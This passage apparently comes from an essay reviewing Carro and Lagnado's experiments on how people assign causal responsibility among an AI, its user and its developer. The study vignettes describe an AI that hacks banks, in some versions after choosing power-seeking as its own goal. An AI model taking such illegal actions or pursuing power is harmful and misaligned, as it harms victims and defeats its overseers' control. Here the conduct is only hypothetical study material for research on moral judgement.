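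Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence that perceived autonomy affects how people assign causes. When the AI merely carried out instructions, participants held the user more responsible, even though the AI was closer to the harm. But their judgements of how causal the AI was did not differ significantly when it had also chosen its own goal, in this case gaining power. Participants seem to have cared about who decided on the hacking, but not much about how far the AI directed itself overall.

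The third study, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack banks and the human did it, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, by about 83 to 57. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack banks, the human scored over 90 and the AI under 30. So people hold a human more responsible than an AI for following the same instruction, perhaps because they assume the human could have refused.

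The last two studies, also with 160 participants each, changed who else was in the story. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests, or had ignored their results, lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. Participants rated the developer as about equally causal in both versions. In the final study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asked only for money, the tool scored 78 as a cause and the language model 69. The user's score fell to 25, from 51 in the second study, although the user had done the same thing. If describing a machine in more detail can halve the user's causal score, these ratings are a poor guide to what the machine itself contributed.

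All five studies used the same kind of crime, and participants judged a story rather than a real case. More importantly, the stories stated who had chosen what, so participants didn't have to work out whether the AI had chosen the hacking or had broken down. No version compared an AI that chose the hacking with one whose memory was faulty or whose priorities an intruder had rewritten. The studies separate the effects of the different parties' roles on people's judgements, but testing whether people excuse a machine as they might excuse Mary because of her toothache would require telling half the participants that the AI had a bad memory module.
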